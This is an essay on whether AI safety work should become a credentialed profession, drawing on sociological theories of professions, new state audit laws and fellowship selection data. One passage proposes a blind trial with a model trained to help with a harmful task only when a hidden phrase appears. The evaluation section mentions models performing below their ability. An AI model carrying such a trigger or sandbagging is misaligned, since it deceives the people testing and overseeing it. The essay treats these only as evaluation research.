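# AI safety as a profession: credentials, licensing and control over who may do the work

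## What a profession is, and why the question now arises for AI safety

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm, whether through accident, misuse or a loss of human control. It began around 2000 among a few people who wrote mostly online, and for most of the time since, anyone could do it without a qualification. Companies, governments and universities now employ people to do this work, and in 2026 Illinois and California passed laws that give one group of them, the auditors, a legal role. Occupations at this stage have often gone on to adopt examinations, registers and licences. Sociologists and economists have long studied what these measures achieve in medicine, engineering and less prestigious trades, and their findings are relevant to whether AI safety should adopt them too.

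### What AI safety workers do

The oldest part of the work is alignment research. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) defines an AI system as aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, whether a person, an institution, or humanity as a whole. Alignment researchers look for training methods that produce such behaviour and for ways to tell whether the training has worked. Much of this is now experimental. A researcher trains a language model, tries to make it misbehave, alters the training and tries again. Others work on interpretability, which means studying the numbers inside a trained network to learn how it produces its output.

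Evaluators measure what models that others have built can do. They might give a model hacking tasks or questions about dangerous biology, under conditions meant to draw out its full ability, and report the results to the developer or a government. Policy workers draft rules, advise legislators and write the internal procedures companies use to decide whether a model is fit for release.

An AI auditor is a person or firm that assesses an AI system, or its developer's controls, on behalf of a third party. The job overlaps with evaluation, but while an evaluator may find that a model can help a novice make a pathogen, an auditor of the company focuses on whether it ran the tests it had promised, who saw the results, and what they did about them.

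A good deal of AI safety work supports the rest of the field. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, calls this "fieldbuilding", which includes teaching courses, running fellowships, matching newcomers with mentors and making grants. Its advisers say it requires no specific experience or credentials. A single qualification in "AI safety" would therefore have to cover people who write training code, lobby parliaments or organise seminars, and it is hard to see what one examination could usefully test in all of them. Most of the serious proposals concern narrower roles, especially auditing.

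### From online forums to statute

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to Burden, the institute first aimed to build a safe advanced AI and only later turned to the dangers such a system would pose. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, so the subject was studied at a university early on, but much of the discussion took place in online communities, notably the forum LessWrong. The Singularity Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2012.

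Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, as neural networks were beginning to succeed at one task after another, and together these developments drew money and researchers to AI safety. In 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley. But David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed the subject as "very fringe".

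Companies were more welcoming. DeepMind offered alignment researchers time and resources from the early 2010s, and OpenAI and Anthropic later built their own teams. Independent non-profits also formed, including Redwood Research in 2021 and the evaluators METR and Apollo Research in 2023. Britain and the United States set up government institutes that year, now called the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the European AI Office followed in 2024. These governments recruited some of their experts from the existing field. Paul Christiano, for example, had worked at OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project, before he became head of safety at the American institute.

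The legal step came in 2026. On 6 July the governor of Illinois signed a law requiring annual independent audits of large AI developers, the first such requirement in the country according to Dougherty (2026) in Capitol News Illinois. A California bill on AI auditors became law on 9 September, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) page. The journalist Richard Ramos reported that it creates a state registry for these auditors.

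By then the public was paying attention too. In the week of the California signing, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was resigning from Anthropic in a post that drew 159 million views. Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, wrote that the risk of AI destroying humanity had gone from a fringe obsession to something everyone was talking about.

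### How many people do this work

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the most detailed public count of people working on AI safety, about 1,100 full-time equivalents in September 2025. (Two people working half-time make one full-time equivalent.) About 600 of these are in technical work and 500 in policy, governance, advocacy and similar work. The analyst used a search engine and an AI research tool to find 70 technical and 45 non-technical organisations, then visited their websites and estimated the staff of each. For organisations that also do other work, he guessed what share of the staff worked on AI safety. In 2022 the same method gave a count of 400 people.

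Readers of the post found both overcounting and undercounting. One, from a Cambridge research centre listed at 25 people, thought perhaps a quarter of its work belonged in the count. An academic objected that the method counts people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations but misses researchers who do the same work in ordinary university departments or Chinese institutes. He expected the omissions to outweigh the excess, and the analyst largely accepted the point. The technical list also includes the non-profit Apart Research twice, with 10 people in the first row and 40 in the second.

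Judging by other rough figures, 1,100 is probably a floor. In the same career review, 80,000 Hours puts the field at a few dozen full-time workers in 2017 and over a thousand by 2025, which roughly agrees. But it also says that nearly 1,000 former students of BlueDot Impact, a small provider of introductory courses, now have full-time AI safety jobs. Both numbers can be right only if almost everyone in the field took BlueDot's courses, or if BlueDot defines an AI safety job much more broadly. For the companies alone, Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that their safety staff might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which means a few hundred people at most. The forum post gives about 110 for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta together.

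It is also more than a year old. The analyst fitted a growth rate of 21% a year to the technical side, which would reach about 750 people by autumn 2026 if the trend held.

British, American and European government bodies account for about 135 of the people listed, roughly one in eight, and university research groups account for a similar number on the technical side. Neither kind of employer can hire as freely as a start-up charity. The supply of newcomers is also growing quickly. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by two training organisations, Kairos and Constellation, that fellowships will train around 2,000 AI safety researchers in 2026, along with some 300 people for other roles. That is twice the number counted in the whole field a year earlier. AI safety has largely judged newcomers by acquaintance and by their writing, which is possible in a community where most people know one another.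 With thousands of strangers applying, employers have reason to want a credential they can check quickly.

### Profession, jurisdiction and closure

A profession is an occupation that claims special knowledge and has some recognised control over its own work, training and entry. Professionalization is the process by which an occupation gains that control, or tries to. AI safety workers claim to know things that other computer scientists do not, but they have hardly any collective control over their field. No body of AI safety workers can set a syllabus that others must follow, discipline a member or keep anyone out. Each employer, funder and fellowship decides only who fills its own places.

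The sociologist Andrew Abbott uses the word jurisdiction for the recognised link between an occupation and a kind of work. Surgeons have jurisdiction over operations because patients, hospitals and courts all take it for granted that surgeons should perform them. Jurisdiction over AI audits is still unsettled. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a term from accounting. The auditor must also have experience of employing or contracting people with "technical expertise in the safety of frontier models", which few accountants have. Either an accounting firm that hires machine-learning researchers or a group of researchers that hires an accountant could claim the work. The Act requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", but its audit provisions name no degree, examination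 or licence that would demonstrate it.

Occupational closure means restricting a kind of work and its rewards to people who meet set conditions. These need not be legal requirements. An employer who considers only applicants with doctorates practises closure, and so do colleagues who hire their friends. Closure does not require a selfish motive either, since people who sincerely want to exclude incompetent workers will also exclude some of their own competitors.

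The case for more formality in AI safety rests partly on trust. Transformer argues that peer review, credentials and long training slow other sciences down but also earn scientists public confidence, and that AI safety gave up this inherited legitimacy when it built its own institutions. Transformer has ties to the field it is criticizing, since its main funder, Coefficient Giving, is also the largest funder of AI safety work. As evidence, Transformer cites a Pew survey in which the vast majority of American adults expressed confidence in scientists. The survey leaves open whether that confidence comes from credentials or from results such as vaccines and weather forecasts.

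### Registration, certification, licensing and accreditation

A credential is a formal mark of qualification, such as a degree, certificate, registration or licence. Credentials differ greatly in what people without them are forbidden to do, and hairdressing is a clear example.

Suppose first that a government registers hairdressers, meaning that it enters them on an official list. To join, a hairdresser might only have to give a name and address and pay a fee, with no one checking whether she can cut hair. If registration is voluntary, an unlisted hairdresser may keep working but cannot call herself registered. If it is compulsory, she breaks the law by working unlisted, however good she is. Customers can use the list to find out who the hairdressers are and where to send a complaint. Even compulsory registration does not show which hairdressers are any good, though customers may well assume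 that it does.

Certification is a body's statement that a person has met its standard. A hairdressers' association could test candidates on a cut and a colour and certify those who pass. Anyone else may still open a salon and charge for haircuts, as long as she does not claim the certificate, and customers who care about it can check for it. Under licensing, the law reserves the work itself for people who have met set qualifications, as it does for hairdressing in American states. An unlicensed hairdresser may not cut hair for pay, even for a customer who knows she has no licence and prefers her.

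Accreditation is formal recognition that a school or testing body is fit to train, test or certify people. It applies to organisations, not to individual hairdressers. On its own it forbids little, because an unaccredited school may still teach. But if the licensing board accepts only training from accredited schools, whoever accredits the schools decides how many places there are and what they cost, and so helps decide who can enter the trade.

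### Certifying competence or restricting entry

The question for AI safety is whether a credential certifies competence, restricts entry, or does both. An example with invented numbers shows why this is hard to tell from the credential itself. Suppose 100 people want to be AI auditors and 60 of them would do the job well. An examination passes 80% of the able candidates and 30% of the others. Of the 60 people who pass, 48 are able, so clients who hire from this group have an 80% chance of getting a good auditor, up from 60%. The examination also shuts out 12 people who would have done good work.

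If the examination instead tested irrelevant facts and passed 60% of each group, sixty people would again pass, but only 36 of them would be able. A client's chance of hiring an able auditor would still be 60%, and 24 good auditors would lose their living if the credential were a legal requirement. The two examinations would look alike from outside, with the same pass rate and perhaps the same fee and an equally impressive certificate. Those who pass may earn more in either case, because there are fewer of them. Telling the examinations apart requires checking the later work of the people who passed, and ideally of some who failed.

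Several kinds of evidence bear on this question, but each answers only part of it. Sociological theory gives reasons to expect that occupations will seek control of valuable work, and suggests what to look for, but it does not settle whether a particular credential is sound. Observers of the AI safety community can describe what its members accept as proof of ability when there is no formal credential. Job advertisements and hiring rules show what employers ask for, which may not be what the job needs. Statutes set out who may do the work and on what terms, and the syllabuses and fees of certificate schemes show what a candidate must know and pay.

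Evidence about effects has to come mostly from elsewhere. Historians of medicine and engineering can follow a credential over decades and see who gained from it, though a field that changes as fast as AI may not follow the same pattern. Economists compare places that license an occupation with places that do not. They can measure pay and the number of practitioners fairly well, but quality much less well. Employers may also use a credential as a signal of a quality they cannot see directly, such as diligence, and a degree can be such a signal even if its content is of no use in the job.

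The most direct test of an examination or credential is its predictive validity, meaning how well it predicts later job performance. Psychologists have run such tests for many occupations. The new statutory auditors have no job performance to measure yet, because the Illinois audit requirement does not begin until January 2028.

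## Sociological theories of how occupations gain control of work

Doctors and lawyers set many of the rules they work under, including who may join them, while most people follow rules set by an employer or a customer. Sociologists have long disagreed about how these professions gained that control. Until about 1970, most argued that society needs professional knowledge and has to trust the people who hold it. The next generation was more suspicious and argued that professionals organise to keep competitors out. Andrew Abbott later studied how occupations compete for the same work. These theories lead to different guesses about what an AI safety credential would do.

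### Knowledge in trusted hands

Talcott Parsons, a leading American sociologist of the mid-twentieth century, summed up the older view in *Professions*, a 1968 encyclopedia entry. He gave three criteria for a profession. Its members have formal technical training, and some institution checks both the training and the people who complete it. They understand their field's knowledge and have the skill to use it. The profession has an institutional means of ensuring that members use their competence responsibly.

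This view starts from the premise that clients cannot judge a professional's work. A patient cannot tell whether a surgeon is about to perform the right operation, and a hospital manager may not be able to either, but other surgeons can. Society therefore lets the profession police itself and in return expects it to put service before profit. Parsons placed universities at the centre of this arrangement because they produce the knowledge and train the people who apply it. In the United States, he wrote, a new applied profession established itself largely by getting a university to accept its training programme.

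AI safety meets these criteria only in part. Its researchers can use what they know, but no institution checks their training across the field or is responsible for how they use it. Parsons also thought that work on large-scale political and social processes was hard to professionalise because ideological commitments kept intruding on it. This obstacle bears on AI policy, where people who disagree about whether anyone should build more advanced AI may find it hard to agree on a neutral test of competence in governing it.

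The main weakness of the theory is that Parsons largely accepted the professions' own account of themselves. He did not show that self-policing protected clients. He noted that American doctors had clung to individual practice for a fee and had tried to discourage colleagues from working in large organisations, which he connected with the guild-like traditions of private practice. This behaviour may also have protected doctors' incomes from cheaper competition.

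### Wilensky's sequence of steps

Wilensky (1964), in *The Professionalization of Everyone?*, kept the emphasis on expertise and service but asked how an occupation becomes a profession. He compared the histories of eighteen occupations and found a typical order. People begin to do the work full time. They then set up a training school. If the school did not begin in a university, it forms a link with one within two or three decades. They form a local association and then a national one, campaign for legal protection, and finally adopt a formal code of ethics.

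Each step could lead to the next. People who make their living from the work care more about its standards than people who do it on the side. A school needs a syllabus, so its teachers have to agree on what a practitioner should know, and its graduates provide a ready supply of members for an association. The association then has the money and contacts to lobby for a law.

AI safety has clearly taken Wilensky's first step, and it has something like training schools in BlueDot's courses and the research fellowships. But the university centres at Oxford and Berkeley came before most of the present courses and fellowships, which run outside universities. The field has no association that examines and disciplines its members, and no code of ethics that binds them all. Illinois and California have already given auditors a place in law, so part of the fourth step, legal protection, has come without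 the third, a professional association. The Illinois law also differs from the legal protection Wilensky had in mind, because it creates demand for audits without reserving them for any one occupation.

Applying Wilensky's sequence to AI safety perhaps raises bigger problems than the odd order. The sequence follows one occupation with one kind of work, and AI safety has several. Auditors could complete every step without interpretability researchers advancing at all. Employment also differs, because law and medicine began as private practice, with each practitioner serving many clients, whereas much technical safety work depends on a few companies with their own hiring standards. An association would struggle to discipline a researcher whom one of those companies wanted to keep. It is also unclear whom the service ideal obliges an evaluator to serve when the developer pays for the evaluation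 and the public bears the risk.

In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Wilensky (1980) looked back on his article and wrote that he had expected future occupations to mix professional and bureaucratic elements. He had also distinguished workers who look to their discipline or profession from careerists and "missionaries". These ideas describe AI safety better than his sequence of professionalization does. The field's founders were missionaries by most standards, while many of its newer members work in companies and state agencies with managers and promotion ladders.

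The sequence has a more basic defect as a theory, because it does not explain why an occupation can found a school and an association and still fail to control any work. Abbott's article *Jurisdictional Conflicts* (1986) argues more generally that earlier research had concentrated on how professions were organised and neglected the work itself.

### Closure: Weber, Parkin and Collins

The German sociologist Max Weber supplied the idea behind most of the theories that are suspicious of occupational control. He argued that a group with some advantage uses a characteristic, such as birth, religion or a diploma, to exclude other people from it. Weber observed that educational certificates limit the number of people eligible for a post, which gives holders an economic advantage and helps to make them a privileged stratum. *The Changing Opportunities of Professionalization for Graduate Occupations*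 (Tholen, 2017) reviews how later writers developed his idea.

In 1979 the British sociologist Frank Parkin divided closure into two processes, exclusion and usurpation. A group practises exclusion when it closes off opportunities to people below it. Usurpation means trying to win advantages from a group above, as when nurses gain the right to prescribe drugs that only doctors could prescribe before. Parkin saw credentials as a particularly effective means of exclusion because they protect every member of a profession regardless of ability, so that a mediocre surgeon has the same licence as an excellent one. He also expected professionals to raise entry requirements whenever a once-scarce qualification became common.

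Randall Collins, an American sociologist writing in the same year, was more sceptical still. He argued that credentials have little to do with how well people perform and that a profession's body of theory mainly gives it prestige. He also thought the ceremonial side of professional work impresses laypeople whether or not it helps them.

Closure theory explains some things that Parsons's view leaves puzzling, such as why entry requirements rise when the work has not become harder. It explains less well why a position is worth guarding. Reviewing Parkin's *Marxism and Class Theory* in the *London Review of Books*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that exclusion and usurpation make sense only if some people are already above others, so the theory presupposes the structure it was meant to replace. Similarly, AI auditors' position will be valuable because a state requires audits and a few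 companies control the models, and both conditions exist before the auditors do anything to restrict entry.

An examination that fairly tests competence also restricts entry, so the existence of a barrier does not show why people built it. Tholen points out that sociologists disagree on whether closure rests on demonstrable competence or on power. Researchers have to check Collins's claim about performance occupation by occupation, since it could be true of estate agents but not of surgeons.

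Estate agents are one of Tholen's examples. Few British estate agents used to have degrees, but a growing number now do. Employers and agents told researchers that the job did not require what graduates had learned at university, though they valued the experience and social skills that students pick up there. Accountancy firms have begun to recruit more school leavers. Tholen concludes that closure through degrees has become harder because so many people have them and the link between what they studied and what they do at work is often unclear.

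Because degrees are common, a new occupation that wants to restrict entry may need a scarcer credential. In AI safety, a place on a selective fellowship has been one possibility. As fellowships multiply, these places will become common too, and if Parkin is right, employers and established researchers will start to ask for more. They might also ask for more because the work has become harder, so anyone testing the theory would have to examine the work as well as the job advertisements.

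### Larson's project and Freidson's third way of organising work

In *The Rise of Professionalism* (1977), Magali Sarfatti Larson developed the idea of closure into an account of how a group acts over time. She defined professionalization as an attempt to turn one scarce resource, special knowledge and skill, into social and economic rewards (quoted in Nnona, *Situating Multidisciplinary Practice Within Social History*, 2006). Larson called this attempt a "professional project".

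Larson traces professions' control of their markets to the difficulty of standardising expert services. A manufacturer can make every kettle alike and let customers inspect one before they buy, but legal advice does not exist until the lawyer gives it, and its quality depends on the lawyer. Professionals who want a recognisable product therefore have to standardise the producers by giving them all similar training. Once clients accept that training as a guarantee, the group can claim the market for itself and its members can rise in status together.

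A report on the risks of an AI model is a service of this kind. A government official who receives conflicting reports from two unfamiliar teams has little basis for choosing between them, and would probably welcome a common training for evaluators. The teams that already taught the approved methods would gain most from it. Some evaluators may want common training because they have seen bad tests, and others because they sell courses. Larson's theory makes it easy to see a strategy behind every reform, but calling the evaluators' joint effort a "project" does not show which motive shaped the result.

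The American sociologist Eliot Freidson began as a critic of doctors. In 1970 he argued that occupations often lengthen their training, and even create a body of theory, to show that they deserve autonomy. He later used the term "labour market shelters" for jobs that people can get only with a particular education. In *Professionalism: The Third Logic* (2001) he set out three ways of organising work. Customers control it in a market, managers in a bureaucracy, and the occupation itself under professionalism.

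In a pure market for model evaluation, a developer chooses its evaluator and can drop one that is too strict. In a bureaucracy, a manager or government official writes a checklist and the evaluator fills it in, even if the checklist leaves out the most worrying behaviour. Under professional control, evaluators decide together what an adequate test includes, and a developer cannot avoid their standard by hiring someone more lenient. This would give an evaluator some protection when she reports bad news, but it would also make it hard for outsiders to correct the evaluators if they were wrong as a group.

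Freidson deliberately made his three types pure, which is also their weakness. Most professionals today are employees, subject to managers and competition as well as to their colleagues' standards. The types help describe such mixtures but do not explain how an occupation gains control of work or keeps it from a rival. Nnona makes the related criticism that theorists in this tradition looked mainly at a profession's dealings with the state, clients and owners of capital, and generally ignored its relations with other professions.

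### Abbott's system of professions

In *The System of Professions* (1988), Andrew Abbott treated professions as parts of one system in which a gain for one is often a loss for another. He argued that every profession's jurisdiction, meaning its control over an area of work, is open to challenge, so the history of professions is mostly a history of disputes over jurisdiction.

Abbott divided professional work into diagnosis, inference and treatment. In diagnosis, the professional gathers information about a client's problem and assigns the problem to a category her profession recognises. Treatment is what she then does about it. Inference is the reasoning that connects the two when the right treatment is not obvious. A doctor needs hardly any inference to treat a bacterial throat infection in a healthy adult, but she needs a great deal when a patient has three illnesses and reacts badly to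 the usual drugs.

A profession's jurisdiction is most secure when the work requires a moderate amount of inference. If each diagnosis leads automatically to a treatment, people with less training can do the work by following a manual, or software can do it. If every case calls for fresh reasoning, the profession has trouble showing that its methods work.

Abstract knowledge lets a profession extend its claims to new problems. Accountants who see their work as testing whether an organisation's controls are reliable, rather than just checking its ledgers, can also offer to check its computer systems or safety procedures. Abbott thought that professions survive competition through this kind of abstraction. But abstraction has a limit, because people may not trust a group that claims expertise in every sort of risk to handle any particular one.

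Contests over work begin when something creates a new kind of work or weakens the group that controls an existing kind, and other groups move in. Nnona lists new technology, new forms of organisation and social movements among the causes, and gives the example of the temperance movement, which took the problem of alcoholism away from doctors and other professionals. Technology created dangerous-capability testing as a new kind of work, and a social movement concerned about AI supplied many of the first testers.

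Occupations also change in response to rivals. *Reinforce, readjust, reclaim* (Møller, Skovsgaard and de Vreese, 2025) uses Abbott's theory to explain how journalism has changed. When material from public relations agents filled American newspapers in the 1920s, journalists set themselves apart by stressing objectivity and balance, a response that Abbott called division. Much later, when bloggers began to compete with them, journalists adopted online methods, which is closer to what he called amalgamation. Abbott described journalism as a "permeable occupation", because people move easily between it and other kinds of writing and can practise it without a journalism degree. AI safety is permeable in the same sense. Abbott did not much care whether permeability disqualified journalism as a profession, since competition had shaped it either way.

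An occupation has to make its claim to three audiences. It seeks official recognition, and perhaps a monopoly, from the law. It tries to persuade the public to bring a certain kind of problem to its members. Its members also have to establish with colleagues and managers who actually does what in the workplace, where the official boundaries blur. A nurse on a busy ward may learn, and regularly do, tasks that only a doctor is supposed to do.

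For *Jurisdictional Conflicts*, Abbott collected complaints about unqualified people doing legal work in England between 1870 and 1940 and in two American states between 1910 and 1950. The lawyers' main competitors were corporations in America and the state in Britain. American lawyers were proud of the treaties they signed with rival occupations, including collection agencies in 1937 and accountants in 1944, but Abbott found that the national meetings and agreements had little to do with what happened in workplaces. Bankers in New York and Pennsylvania took so little notice of state-level agreements that the lawyers had to keep negotiating new ones.

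Few contests between professions end with one holding full jurisdiction, the most complete of the settlements Abbott described. One profession may instead supervise another, as doctors long supervised nurses. Two may divide a job between them, as architects and structural engineers do with a building. A profession may lose control of the practice but keep control of the theory, roughly as psychiatrists did when psychologists and social workers took up psychotherapy. A group may also only advise on work that others control. Or rivals may serve different clients, with one taking large companies and the other taking everyone else.

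Outside events can decide which occupation controls an area of work, as a dispute between accountants and lawyers around 2000 shows. According to Nnona, accountants had been expanding into consulting and litigation support since the 1980s, and wanted to practise jointly with lawyers and share their fees. A commission of the American Bar Association recommended allowing both in July 2000, but the association's House of Delegates voted the proposal down. State bar committees continued to debate it until the Enron scandal of late 2001 and others in 2002 damaged the accountants' credibility. Congress then restricted the services that accountants could sell to companies they audited. The accountants lost ground because of their conduct as auditors, and the quality of their legal advice had little to do with it.

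Abbott's theory fits such episodes easily, which is also a reason for caution. After a change of jurisdiction, a historian can usually find an earlier disturbance, but predicting the winner is much harder. The theory also does not show that the winner does the work better. A group may prevail because it has stronger arguments before a legislature, or because its rival was involved in a scandal that year.

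### Testing for dangerous capabilities as professional work

An invented case shows how Abbott's three steps apply to AI safety. A developer wants to release a model that may be able to break into computer networks. Evaluators give it 20 hacking tasks. It completes 6 with ordinary instructions and 13 when they give it better tools and ten attempts at each task.

The test is the diagnosis, and machine-learning researchers have a good claim to it because they know how to draw out a model's full ability and how to check whether the model is performing below that ability. Drawing out the full ability accounts for the difference between 6 and 13. Security specialists can reply that the figure of 13 means little unless the tasks resemble the networks that real attackers face. Virologists would make the same objection to a test about dangerous biology.

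To estimate the risk from a score of 13 out of 20, someone has to judge who would use the model for an attack, how much it would help them compared with the tools they already have, and how much damage would follow. This judgment is the inference, and the groups that could claim it reason differently. Security specialists would start from the attackers they know. Safety engineers, who study how aircraft and chemical plants fail, would trace each route from release to harm and ask what could block it. Lawyers would ask whether the score exceeds a limit set by a statute or the company's published policy. If the policy sets the limit at 15, a lawyer may see no obstacle to release, while a safety engineer objects that only one filter would keep a criminal from using the model for an attack.

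The treatment in this case is the safeguard. Machine-learning researchers could train the model to refuse requests for help with hacking, or build a better filter. Security specialists could restrict the model to customers whose identity the company has checked and protect it from theft. Lawyers can write terms of use that forbid hacking, though these will not stop someone who intends to break the law. Safety engineers may insist on a second barrier that would still work if the first failed.

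Accountants have no obvious claim to perform any of the three steps, but they have a plausible claim to check all of them. They could check whether the company ran the 20 tasks, recorded every attempt, reported 13 rather than 6, and switched on the safeguard it had promised. Accountants know how to answer such questions in a bank or a factory, and the accounting language of the Illinois Act suits them well. But an auditor who cannot tell that the tasks were too easy could approve a bad test that was well documented.

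The closest evidence on how such groups might share the work comes from English accounting and law firms. *How Professional Actions Connect and Protect* (Faulconbridge, Henriksen and Seabrooke, 2021) reports that when these firms adopted AI tools, they hired technologists and let them help with the early analysis, such as selecting audit samples or reviewing documents. In Abbott's terms, this work is diagnosis. Accountants and lawyers mostly kept inference (interpreting the results) and treatment (deciding what to do). Some firms nevertheless made technologists partners.

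An accounting firm could organise AI audits in the same way, with machine-learning researchers running the tests and a partner signing the opinion. But the English firms already had recognised control of auditing and legal advice when the technologists arrived. In AI safety the technologists came first and have written both the tests and much of the argument about what the results mean, so they might hire the accountants rather than work for them.

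Inference is likely to be the most contested step, since nobody has an established method for turning a test score into a probability of catastrophe. Several kinds of expert can therefore claim this work, and it is hard for any of them to prove the others wrong. Control of diagnosis may become less valuable if evaluators can automate more of the testing. Like the lawyers Abbott studied, independent evaluators may also compete mainly with organisations, since a developer can use its own safety team and a government institute can do the tests itself.

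### Observations that would favour closure theory

Suppose evaluators form an association and persuade a state to make the association's certificate compulsory. Pay could rise whether the certificate is sound or worthless, so deciding between the two views requires evidence other than pay.

The timing of new requirements can help distinguish Parkin's account from Parsons's. If the association raises its requirements after every surge of applicants, and cannot point to a bad evaluation that the new rule would have prevented, Parkin's account looks more plausible. A rule that follows a specific failure and addresses its cause favors Parsons's. Exemptions for existing practitioners are more ambiguous. The association could reasonably argue that experienced evaluators have already shown what they can do and that the work cannot stop while they sit an examination. That argument is weaker if the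 association never checks their work and makes equally experienced outsiders start from the beginning.

Whether people could prove their ability by another route would also matter. Suppose a self-taught researcher finds a dangerous capability that certified evaluators missed. An association concerned with competence would have good reason to let her take the examination at once. If it insisted on two years at an approved school, closure theorists would ask who owned the schools. They would also look at how the association handled complaints. An association that pursues uncertified competitors but almost never disciplines careless members is protecting its market, even if it serves other purposes too.

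A blind trial would provide the most telling evidence. Researchers could train a model to help with a harmful task only when a request contains an unusual phrase, then give it to certified and uncertified teams without telling them what to look for. If both groups found the hidden behaviour in eight trials out of ten, the certificate would not be selecting for this skill, and closure theory would gain support. If certified teams found it in eight trials and uncertified teams in only three, the result would favour the view that the certificate protects the public, provided both groups had the same time, computing power and access to the model.

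## How people gain standing in the AI safety community

AI safety employers have no exam results to judge newcomers by, so they rely on informal credentials, mainly fellowships, forum posts, papers, recommendations and trial work.

### A study of the community

The main academic account of this system is *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang. The project began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency businessman Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into the field through his FTX Future Fund. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she had for years met a tight-knit group at academic and industry events and wanted to see how the money would affect its influence.

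An epistemic culture is the set of habits by which a group produces knowledge and decides what to believe. Ahmed and her colleagues looked for these habits at four sites. A talk summary from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, lists them as online community-building, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. Community-building covers web forums and careers advice. Their qualitative study describes what people do at each site and how the sites support one another.

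It opens with an imagined computer science student who joins a club, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and follows the debates on the forums. She decides to work on risks from AI and takes a job at a company that builds language models. Through forums and careers advisers, someone like her learns the field's vocabulary and where to look for work. Forecasters put dates and probabilities on the dangers, which makes the work seem urgent. Research papers frame the dangers as technical problems, and prizes pay people to attempt them. A newcomer who does well in one of these areas becomes known in the others.

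Ahmed and her colleagues concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one community with shared values and methods. Many members came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, or believed that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports that the study also noted that the community relied heavily on trust and reputation, and that its members risked coming to think alike. If the study is right, newcomers gain standing partly by sharing the community's values. Some outsiders, however, simply wanted funding. Ahmed told Hendrix that the FTX fund had paid for computer science professors to take a semester off teaching, and that some of them knew little about the ideas that motivated the funding.

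The study is better evidence of how the community spreads its ideas than of who gets hired. It does not measure how many people enter through each site, and it began before governments had set up their AI institutes. It also does not cover the neighbouring field of AI ethics, so it cannot show that AI safety is unusually closed. The paper also had friendly reviewers, since contributors to its special issue of the journal *First Monday* reviewed one another's work. The editors said that several of the issue's papers had been difficult to publish elsewhere.

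### Selective fellowships

A fellowship pays a newcomer to do research for a few months under an experienced mentor. MATS, one of the best known, runs for twelve weeks in Berkeley, London or online and provides a $15,000 stipend and housing, according to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*. Its mentors come from companies such as Anthropic, from non-profits and from Britain's AI Security Institute.

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives unusually detailed figures on selection for that summer. Of 2,203 applicants, 1,991 passed a first screen by a language model. Language models then scored the applications against set criteria, and 804 people went on to the mentors. The mentors shortlisted 189 of them, and 126 received offers, or 5.7% of all applicants.

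An employer who sees MATS on a CV knows that the candidate was selected from a competitive pool and then worked under an expert's supervision for three months. It is less clear how much the candidate learned. When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025, 32 credited the programme with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with giving them professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. The survey probably over-represents successful alumni, since people chose whether to answer. Even so, it suggests that the fellowship is valuable both as training and as a signal to employers.

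MATS's scoring favoured people already close to the field. On the largest track, experimental research, research skills made up half of an applicant's score, and MATS multiplied that half by 0.6 for applicants whose experience was distant from the mentors' topics. They needed a research score two-thirds higher than an insider's to get the same credit. This may be a sensible way to fill a twelve-week programme, but it works against a good physicist or economist who wants to change fields. Twelve weeks is also a long time for anyone with a permanent job or small children.

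Opinions may also matter. MATS asked applicants to rank the risks from AI and scored each answer by how closely it matched a reference ordering. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that mentors shortlisted 15.1% of applicants in the best-matching fifth and 3.8% in the worst-matching fifth. The score is not part of the published formula for the experimental track, so the gap may partly reflect that people who know the field's arguments also have more relevant experience. But MATS called the question a low-effort and effective screen and recommended keeping it, which could exclude able engineers who rank the risks differently.

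A few people got in by a separate route. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda trains and selects his own fellows alongside the main process. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* identifies 14 of his trainees who failed the second stage, 8 of whom still made a shortlist. Nanda may have seen ability that the formula missed or preferred people he had trained himself, but 14 cases are too few to tell.

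MATS also let through 14 applicants who had missed the cut but done very well on CodeSignal, a commercial coding test, and mentors shortlisted 5 of them. Across three cohorts, however, MATS (2026) found that CodeSignal scores predicted who got in but had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings of the people admitted. Most of those people could presumably code well, so the test might still help to rule out weak programmers.

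### Forum posts, papers and code

Anyone can post on LessWrong, so an unknown person with no degree or employer behind them can show how they reason by writing a good post. Its offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, is more selective. Transformer reports that writers must first earn "significant trust" from existing members, for instance by posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong. The moderators do not consider a professional job in alignment sufficient. This is probably the field's closest equivalent to a professional association's membership rule, though it controls only who may post on one website.

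A forum post shows less about whether its writer can run an experiment. The format also suits people who write fluent English, have free evenings and like the way people argue on LessWrong. Some people dislike that style, and David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, has written that certain claims on the site lead established academics to think its users are confident and ignorant.

Papers and public code are closer to the job itself, because other researchers can check the results and run the programs. MATS found that an applicant's publication record was the most consistent signal across its cohorts. The signal was not strong, since everything in the applications together explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort. When a paper has many authors, it is also hard to tell what each one contributed.

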